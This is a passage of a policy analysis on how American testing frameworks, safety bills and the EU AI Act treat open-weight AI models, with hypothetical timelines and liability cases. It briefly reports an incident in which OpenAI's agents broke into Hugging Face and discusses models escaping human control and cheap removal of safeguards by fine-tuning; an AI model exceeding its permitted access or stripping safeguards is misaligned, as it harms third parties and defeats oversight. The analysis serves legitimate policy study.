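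Another argument is that delays could hurt small developers. A company with as many chips as Reflection used for Beam might pay about $30 million to rent them during a 30-day wait, but it wouldn't waste most of that money because it could use the chips to train its next model. The lost time would be more serious. If a rival is likely to match a model within five months, a one-month wait uses up a fifth of its developer's lead. An established company can rely on income from its other products during that month, but a start-up that needs a successful release to raise money may not have that option.

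This is a good reason to help small companies, but the exemption is a poor way to do it. Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, gets the exemption, while a small start-up with a very capable closed model does not. The government could instead test small developers' models faster or pay for the work. Developers could also reduce the delay by handing over a nearly finished version while they prepare for release.

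The argument that probably matters most to the White House is that developers may build on Chinese open models if American ones have to wait for a test and Chinese ones don't. 凤凰网 reports that officials worry tests of up to 30 days could hold back AI development, and that the framework is voluntary largely because Trump insists formal regulation would help China overtake the United States.

A month's delay probably matters less to this competition than price and quality. Amazon's Ergo came out 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro and did worse on most public tests. Releasing it a month earlier would have put it only a few days ahead of Kimi. Chinese companies also sometimes delay releases. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing, and if Beijing adopts its draft export controls, some Chinese developers may have to wait for a licence.

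The exemption could lose American open developers customers. According to 凤凰网, officials worried that if only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper. In PYMNTS's view, the gap had already started to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants choosing an AI supplier. A bank's security team could reasonably prefer a model that the government has examined for a month to one it chose not to examine. Some officials feared that this disadvantage would discourage companies from developing open models. A promotion policy that relies on foreign companies trusting American models would face the same problem.

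### Testing what cannot be recalled

The main objection to the exemption is that testing matters most when a release is irreversible. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has an undetected ability that would let attackers do $20 million of damage a month. If the model is closed, the attacks last two months, because someone notices them after a month and the developer takes another month to block them. The expected damage is 0.10 × 2 × $20 million = $4 million. If the model is open, the attacks continue for the ten months it takes defenders to repair the vulnerable systems. The expected damage is then 0.10 × 10 × $20 million = $20 million. A test that reliably caught the problem and led the developer to delay release until the model was safe would prevent five times as much expected damage for the open model.

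This calculation assumes that attackers have no equally good alternative and that the developer acts on the result. Under a voluntary framework, a company could learn from the National Security Agency that its model can break into hospital networks and still publish the model the next day. That seems unlikely for a large American company with government contracts and a reputation to protect, but less so for a start-up about to run out of money.

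The government would also need to test an open model differently. The testers should retrain the model to comply with harmful requests and then measure what it can do, rather than check whether filters and account bans stop an attacker. If the result is bad, the developer could not fix the problem with a better filter. It would have to delay publication, remove dangerous abilities through further training, or offer the model only as a service. A developer is more likely to consider these expensive choices before it has announced a release date.

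### An example with dates

In a hypothetical case, an American company finishes a closed model in late summer 2026 and follows the order's timetable. An American open developer matches the model's cyber abilities four to seven months after the model's public release.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The government gets access to the closed model |
| 1 October 2026 | Trusted partners get access |
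| 1 November 2026 | The public gets access, with safeguards |
| 1 March to 1 June 2027 | The open developer publishes its model, untested |

Officials learn from the September test what kinds of attack are now possible, and they can start checking their own systems. The company may also improve its safeguards in response. But those safeguards keep the ability from attackers only until the open model comes out in March or June. An attacker whom the closed service turned away can then download the open model, remove its safeguards and run it on rented machines.

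The interval still gives defenders time to prepare. The government has six to nine months between first seeing the ability and facing attackers who can download a model that has it. The trusted partners have five to eight months, and everyone else has four to seven. The general public benefits less from this time than the partners do, because the safeguards may block a hospital's request to look for weaknesses in its own network. Trump's order partly addresses this by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

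How much the defenders gain depends on how fast they work. Suppose the trusted partners find 10,000 serious flaws at the start of October, about as many as defenders found with Mythos Preview, and software maintainers fix 1,500 a month. By 1 March they would have fixed 7,500, so an open model released that day would arrive with 2,500 flaws still open to attack. If the model were released on 1 June instead, they would have fixed all the flaws more than a month earlier. In practice, some systems would stay vulnerable for longer because users also have to install the fixes.

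The first test was useful even though an open model followed, because it allowed repairs to start early. But it couldn't show which of the remaining flaws the open model would be good at exploiting. Models with similar average scores can have quite different strengths, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed.

Officials could have answered that question with a second test. If the open developer had given the government access on 30 January, for a release on 1 March, officials could have spent February telling maintainers which flaws to fix first, without delaying the release. If the results had been bad enough for the developer to wait another month, maintainers could have fixed 1,500 more flaws.

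Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, came out 148 days after Mythos 5 and roughly matches it at hacking. Ending the American exemption would have made no difference, because Moonshot was never going to submit its model to the National Security Agency. Now that attackers can download K3.1 Pro, an American open-weight model with the same abilities would add much less risk.

The exemption is therefore probably doing little harm now. It would do more if an American open model became the first to give attackers some new ability, which could well happen if the administration succeeds in retaking the lead.

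### The order and accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and, with the heads of several AI companies, a voluntary safety accord. Neither is known to have changed the treatment of open models.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that this is now the preferred term in federal documents and communications.

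The accord has more substance. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
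- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees all this work.

The terms that Mascellino describes make no exception for open weights, so Meta and Nvidia have apparently promised to apply the controls to any frontier model they publish. The terms also cover biological and chemical risks, which the June order's tests leave out. In these respects the accord is stricter for open developers than the August framework.

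It does not replace a government test, though, because an auditor can find that a company's controls work well without trying to get the model to attack anything. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Meta can keep that promise for its own service but not for copies that other people modify. Amazon and Reflection, which published two of the three large American open models of that autumn, did not sign.

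The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the accord leaves open turning the measures into law later, but that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them.

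### What is still unknown

As of 13 October, the White House had not published the August framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, says outsiders therefore do not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The analysis calls the system a "de facto" licensing regime.

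Because it is unclear which models the testing covers, nobody outside the process can tell whether officials have ended the exemption, as WIRED's source expected. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since reached roughly the level that the source named, but no public test has shown an American open model reaching it. If the exemption still stands, the White House could soon have to decide whether to end it as the source predicted.

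Secrecy is a particular problem for open developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left them out when previewing the framework, and describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the document published. OpenAI can ask the officials it already deals with what "state of the art" means, but a small open developer may not find out that the rules have changed until it is ready to publish. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them, but that is no reason to keep secret whether open models are exempt.

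Whether the framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments matters because Britain's AISI has done much of the best public testing of open models. AISI can download a published model without permission, but it needs the developer's help to test one before publication. If the framework does restrict sharing, a participating closed developer might have to withhold its model from AISI until the US government finishes testing. An exempt open developer could presumably still ask AISI for an independent test, even if the US government didn't offer one.

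## American safety bills and the duties they place on open developers

The White House could exempt open models from its tests without anyone's approval because the tests are voluntary. A safety law creates binding duties, and a single word can determine whether a developer may still publish its weights. For example, a duty to secure a model's weights would forbid open release unless it covered only *nonpublic* weights, as the duty in the main federal bill does. The bill's drafters could learn from the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that many open developers regarded as a ban.

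### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights and build in a way to shut the model down. The developer would then have had to test the model for "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

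The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. Nobody can switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so a developer bound by the duty could never publish weights. Wiener solved this problem by amending the bill to cover only copies under the developer's control. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, still argued in *Fortune* that August that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete. Her objection was weak against the amended text, because programmers who had downloaded the model would keep it.

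Derivative models were a more serious problem. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An August amendment clarified that the original developer remained responsible for any derivative that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million rents 5 million hours, far more than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals. Before publishing a model, the company would have had to consider what a well-funded stranger could turn it into. This is sensible because a release can't be reversed, but it might well have led companies to keep the weights of very capable models private.

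Other August amendments softened the bill. Developers would have had to show "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Wiener also dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should consider whether people used a model in risky settings. Neither objection defends open release, and the first could equally support regulating small open models that SB 1047 would not have covered.

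### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that the next state bills focused on transparency and less on liability, partly because of this controversy. Newsom signed California's SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus around such plans.

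The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, borrows much of this design:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over three years |
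| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per day |

The New York legislature's original version of RAISE would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this rule and brought the law close to California's. Neither law lets an official stop a release.

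Under SB 53, a large developer can still bind itself, because it must comply with its own published plan. A company that promised not to publish the weights of a model with certain biological abilities would break the law by publishing them. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the plan if it publishes its reasons. Because its promises are binding, a cautious company has a reason to promise less.

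### Duties that need continuing control

An open developer can meet most duties that apply before it releases a model's weights, such as writing a plan, testing the model, hiring an auditor, publishing the results and guarding the weights until release. After release, it cannot monitor what people do with their copies, correct a flaw in them or take them back.

Incident reporting rules are easy for an open developer to comply with, but they will probably produce less information than they would from the operator of a closed model, which may find an attack in its own records. An open developer may first learn of an attack from a newspaper, and if the reporting deadline runs from discovery, officials will receive the developer's report no earlier than they could have read the news.

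The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July 2026, would bring back shutdown duties. Lieu's office describes it as a way to guarantee that the largest developers can stop a model that malfunctions or escapes human control. An open developer could comply if the duty covers only systems that a company runs. But if it also covers downloaded copies, it would effectively ban publishing the model, as SB 1047's first version might have done.

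### How the FRONTIER Act treats published weights

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill neither exempts open models nor forbids them. In the July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three pieces of wording matter most:

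- To "deploy" a model includes giving it to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights is therefore a deployment.
- Releasing weights is an example of a "substantial modification" if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that has sold access to a model for a month would have to report on the risks again before it published the weights.
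- The cybersecurity duty applies to "nonpublic model weights".

The second provision is especially useful, because publication can make a model more dangerous even when the model itself has not changed.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that depend on a developer's size. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's abilities, intended uses and risks by the time it deploys the model, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a risk plan and undergo a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must retain a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether they control catastrophic risks adequately.

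The revenue tests happen to favour open developers, who earn nothing from a download. A start-up could spend $3 billion on AI, earn $40 million and have to file only these basic reports, with no risk plan or audit. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so this start-up would not have had to file even those reports.

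The verification organisations may be stricter with open models. An organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to control catastrophic risks inadequately, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. It can recommend a fix for a closed model after release, but it has to find any problem in an open model before publication.

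The bill's definition of catastrophic risk raises the problem of marginal risk again. It covers a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this is by giving help that is "not publicly available" with a weapon. A company could argue that its model's help doesn't qualify because anyone can download Kimi and get the same help. But a separate exclusion for public information counts only sources "other than a foundation model", which suggests that Kimi shouldn't count. If Kimi does count, a developer that trails the best open model has little to worry about, but if it doesn't, every release has to be safe compared with a library or a search engine.

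Some of the incident rules also fit open models badly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that three of the four reportable events need not involve harm. One is unauthorised modification of a model's weights. A permissive licence authorises almost any modification, but if a licence forbids military use, as Meta's did for Llama, it is unclear whether the company has to report every prohibited version it hears about. Another of the three is "loss of control" of a model, which the July text doesn't define. It presumably means the model has escaped human control, since otherwise every open release would be an incident.

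The Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day. An order could stop an open release as late as the night before publication. After publication, it could make the developer stop distributing the model. But orders bind only frontier developers, so someone who has only downloaded a copy could keep using it. The July text also makes these orders the only way a federal official can restrict a model on such grounds. That would presumably have prevented the administration from using export controls against Fable 5 if it had relied on the same danger.

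Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The July text would have overridden state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, including much of SB 53 and RAISE. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise current practice. For instance, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration later gave the "green light" for a broad launch.

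An approval system makes officials more cautious about open models than about closed ones, even if the law applies the same standard to both. An official who is 95% sure that a model is safe can let a company offer it as a service and withdraw permission if it proves unsafe. If the company publishes the weights, withdrawing permission will achieve very little. The official will therefore want more evidence, and the open developer will probably wait longer.

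The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs says the bill also provides civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). MONITOR and FRONTIER both leave the testing to independent organisations instead.

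Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights in any of the three proposals. If "release" in MONITOR and SAFE includes publishing weights, as it does in ordinary speech, both would let officials veto open models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that expressly counts open-source release as deployment and forbids it unless the developer has taken part in government testing. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were drafting another bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models.

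SAFE's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. With a lag of four to seven months, open models published just before then could match the cyber abilities of closed models from early 2028 without having gone through the new tests.

### Liability for a modified model

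SB 53 and RAISE don't give victims of a misused model a right to compensation. Victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law, and there is little case law on modified open-weight models.

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A criminal's deliberate act often breaks the chain of causation, but it may not if the risk of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. A developer that had published test results showing that its model could write working attacks would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. Transparency laws may therefore help victims sue, even though the laws themselves create no liability.

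Product liability law has dealt with removed safeguards for decades, and three cases from New York's highest court are a useful guide. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker was injured after a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable because the machine had been safe when the manufacturer sold it. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard proceed because the manufacturer might have designed the forklift for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the court held that a manufacturer might still have a duty to warn.

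An open developer would compare itself to Reed-Prentice, since a stranger removed the model's refusals. A victim would reply that an open model is more like the forklift, because the developer published the weights so that people could change them and knew how easily the safeguards came off. The victim's comparison seems closer to how most current models work, but the case might fail before a court considered it, because the law is unsettled on whether a free file is a "product". A disclaimer in the model's licence would matter less, since a hospital that never downloaded the model never agreed to it.

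SAFE would change this by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That clearly fits an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the original developer would be liable when a criminal tells a modified model to attack a hospital, because the criminal intended the attack and the developer did not. Liability would also depend on whether the modified copy still counts as the developer's model. If it does, publishing weights could expose a company to claims over copies it has never seen.

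### One release under six sets of rules

Suppose an American company with $1 billion in yearly revenue publishes a model close to the frontier. The final training run took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and $300 million of computing, and the company has spent $4 billion on AI in three years. A month later, a stranger spends $50,000 to remove the safeguards and posts the result. Criminals have this version attack an electricity company without supervision, and it does $1.2 billion of damage.

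The table assumes that each law or bill was in force. The company counts as large, but not very large, under the FRONTIER Act.

| Law or bill | Before publication | Power to block the release | After the attack | Liability for the modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Test, and withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | A court, at the attorney general's request | Report within 72 hours | Penalty of up to $30 million if the company failed to take reasonable care |
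| SB 53 | Publish a plan and a report on the model | None | Report within 15 days of discovery | None beyond penalties for breaking its own duties |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | None | Report within 72 hours | None beyond penalties for breaking its own duties |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Publish a plan and a report, with yearly audits | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours, and perhaps stop distributing the model | None beyond penalties for breaking its own duties |
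| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval | The regulator, by refusing approval | Not reported | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Pass government tests | Commerce Secretary | Possible emergency order to stop | Possible, if the attack counts as an unintended action of the company's model |

SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, which gives the $30 million. This is only 2.5% of the damage, and it would have gone to the state. Ordinary lawsuits would remain possible under SB 53 and RAISE, and the July FRONTIER text also preserves generally applicable laws.

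SB 53 might not have treated the attack as a catastrophic risk if the criminals had directed every step themselves, because the cyberattack part of its definition concerns a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. The July FRONTIER text would probably still apply, because it also includes help in developing a "cyber weapon".

It is unclear whether someone who fine-tunes an open model to remove its safeguards counts as a frontier developer under FRONTIER. The bill counts the computing for the original training run together with any fine-tuning, so on a literal reading the modified copy is a frontier model, even if the fine-tuning added only 10²² operations, or 0.005% of the total. The person who modified it might then be a frontier developer who owes the government a report. This is probably unintended, since it would turn many hobbyists into frontier developers, and the regulator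 could clarify this.

Only MONITOR and SAFE require anyone outside the company to approve the model before publication. Under the other four, the company could release the model if it judged the risk acceptable and nobody intervened in time.

### Whom the duties favour

Opponents argue that such laws help closed companies, because a closed developer can satisfy a regulator by promising to monitor its users and an open developer cannot. Leading closed companies have also supported some of the rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports one endorsement. On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open weights while wanting to ban everything that makes them good.

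Commercial interest doesn't fully explain closed developers' positions on safety bills. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, even though the bill would have burdened Meta's open models more than OpenAI's own. The argument that safety duties favor closed developers is also weak against yearly audits, which an open developer can arrange as easily as a closed one. It is much stronger against liability for derivatives, because a closed developer can see and limit what its customers build.

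The other complaint is that American duties would help foreign developers. The July FRONTIER text covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include Moonshot if it sells to Americans. But collecting $1 million a day from a company whose staff and assets are in Beijing would be hard, and sending an auditor there would be harder. Moonshot could publish its next model on schedule while an American competitor waited for approval. The disadvantage to American developers would be small under a law that requires only reports, but could be large under MONITOR or SAFE if approval took months.

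Supporters reply that the thresholds spare small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of FRONTIER, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The costs should be modest for those companies. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be half a percent of the $1 billion a developer must have spent on AI before it needs one.

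The thresholds may exempt too many models. A standard estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the threshold. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. One that used 50 billion per token and trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, plus any used for reinforcement learning. Such a model could be very capable, especially if its developer had distilled it from a stronger one, and its developer would still have no duties under the bill. The July text lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too.

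Supporters also say that harm doesn't depend on the licence. The electricity company loses $1.2 billion whether the criminals downloaded the model or rented it. This supports testing open and closed models for the same dangers, and being stricter about a release that nobody can reverse. But it is a poor reason to require an off switch from open developers, who can't shut down downloaded copies and could comply only by keeping the weights private. A legislature can instead forbid the most dangerous open releases directly, as New York's original bill did, and leave developers free to publish the rest.

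## The European Union's AI Act and its exemptions for open models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a binding law of the kind that Congress is debating. It exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

### What open developers do not have to do

The Act's rules for models apply only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Whoever first offers such a model in the EU under their own name is its provider and must follow the rules. Uploading the model to a public site counts as offering it, even if the developer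 charges nothing and is based in China.

If the model is open and poses no systemic risk, its provider escapes three duties:

- Keeping technical documentation for the authorities on how it trained and tested the model, including the results.
- Preparing documentation for companies that want to build the model into their products.
- Appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

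Providers of open models must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honouring owners' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's reason is that releasing a model under a free licence reveals little about its training data.

Regulators give up fairly little through the AI Act's exemption for open models. To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and describe its architecture, capabilities and limitations, so companies that build on the model can find much of the information they need. Regulators mainly lose the developer's record of its own tests, but they can download the model and test it themselves.

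### What counts as open source

The text of the exemption, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. In its guidelines the Commission reads this strictly. A licence fails if it does any of the following:

- Allows only research or other non-commercial use.
- Forbids people to pass the model on.
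- Requires a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users.
- Requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

By this reading, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo probably don't count as open source, because companies above a revenue limit need a separate agreement to sell access to the models. Reflection's Beam probably meets the licence requirement because it uses the Apache 2.0 licence.

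The developer can't charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. It counts as charging if the developer requires users to buy a support contract, makes the model free for academic use but not for commercial use, or offers it only on a site that shows paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. The developer can still sell optional support or a premium version, so a company can give away a small model and sell a better one.

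Developers can take some safety precautions without losing the exemption. They may verify who is downloading the model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, and they may forbid uses that would seriously threaten public safety.

The Act requires only a summary of training data from open developers and doesn't require them to publish their training code, so its standard for open source is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition. Many models that are strictly only open-weight therefore count as open source under EU law. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

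### Where the exemption ends

According to *Recital 104* of the AI Act, a model's transparency and open licence are not a sufficient reason to exempt its provider from the Act's obligations if the model poses a systemic risk. The EU accepts openness as a partial substitute for documentation, but not for safety work. This distinction is sensible because openness doesn't prevent misuse.

The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Meta's Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well above the European threshold and below the American one. Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether the presumption applies. *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, treats advanced models with at least 70 billion parameters as systemic risks. But the Swiss model Apertus has 70 billion parameters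 and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 63% of the European threshold.

Distillation makes it easier to stay below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission counts the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, but not the computing used to train the model that generates it. For example, a developer might train a model with 20 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a model with 200 billion active parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that would add 4 × 10²³. The new model's count would be 4 × 10²⁴, or 40% of the threshold, even if training the larger model took 3.6 × 10²⁵. If someone notices such a model, the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk because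 of its capabilities.

A provider can also argue that its model doesn't belong in the class, but it has to comply while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, which is especially sensible for open models because users can remove the safeguards. It will consider evidence that the model is not among the most advanced, and it expects that standard to rise as models improve. An open developer six months behind the frontier might therefore try to avoid the safety duties this way. If this worked, the rule would have the same weakness as a moving "state of the art" test in Washington.

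### Two releases compared

Suppose a university in Portugal trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens and publishes it under a free licence. The training takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, just enough to make it a general-purpose model. Suppose also that a company in Singapore trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and publishes the weights under the same licence.

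| Duty | University's model | Company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluating the model and reducing systemic risks | No | Yes |
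| Reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model | No | Yes |

The university may have even fewer duties than this. The Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and the university could argue that publishing research isn't commercial.

The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice could come before training starts. The company doesn't need permission to publish the model, but the Commission may know about the release months beforehand.

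The safety duties last for the model's whole life, but an open developer can't fix other people's copies or keep published weights secret. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025 to help providers comply, sensibly requires signatories to protect the weights only until they publish them. It also lets them skip these security measures for a model that is less capable than one people can already download, which reflects the marginal-risk argument.

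### When someone else modifies the model

The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Otherwise, the Act would cover thousands of hobbyists who fine-tune open models. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't determine or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

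For Apertus, the limit of a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train it on 5 trillion more tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission accepts that few modifications reach the limit at present. Someone who reached it with a model not classed as posing systemic risk would have to document only the modification and the new data. With a systemic-risk model, they would also take on all the safety duties.

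This test works badly for removed safeguards. A third of the Singaporean company's computing is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, while removing the refusals might take 10²², or 400 times less. Under the rough test, the person who removed them would have no obligations under the rules for models. Neither would someone who used a hundred times as much computing as that to improve the model's Estonian, though this would add far less risk. The Commission calls the one-third figure "indicative", so it could still decide that removing safeguards is a significant change. It would then have to find the person responsible, who may have posted the new version anonymously.

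Most of the responsibility therefore stays with the original developer. The Commission shifts it to whoever makes a very large modification because the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee the effects, which implies that developers should foresee the effects of small modifications. Before publishing a model above the threshold, a company should at least test it with its refusals removed.

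A developer can also avoid responsibility by clearly prohibiting people from distributing or using its model in the EU. A company that puts the model into a European product anyway counts as the model's provider, so a small software firm could have to summarise training data it has never seen.

### The 2026 amendments

The simplification package that the EU adopted in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends many parts of the AI Act but not the articles that contain the computing threshold, the open-source exemption and the systemic-risk duties. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the package doesn't suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The package's main concession to industry was to delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, until December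 2027 or August 2028.

Two of the changes affect open developers. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent legal guide, puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Act's separate exemption for open-source systems, meaning finished applications, doesn't extend to banned practices, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*.

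Legislators allowed for the fact that providers have limited control over a system after release. A provider that learns of misuse only has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it distributed the system, and legislators mention open-source releases as an example. The ban also applies only if users can produce such images without "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether running a ready-made script that removes the safeguards would count as significant.

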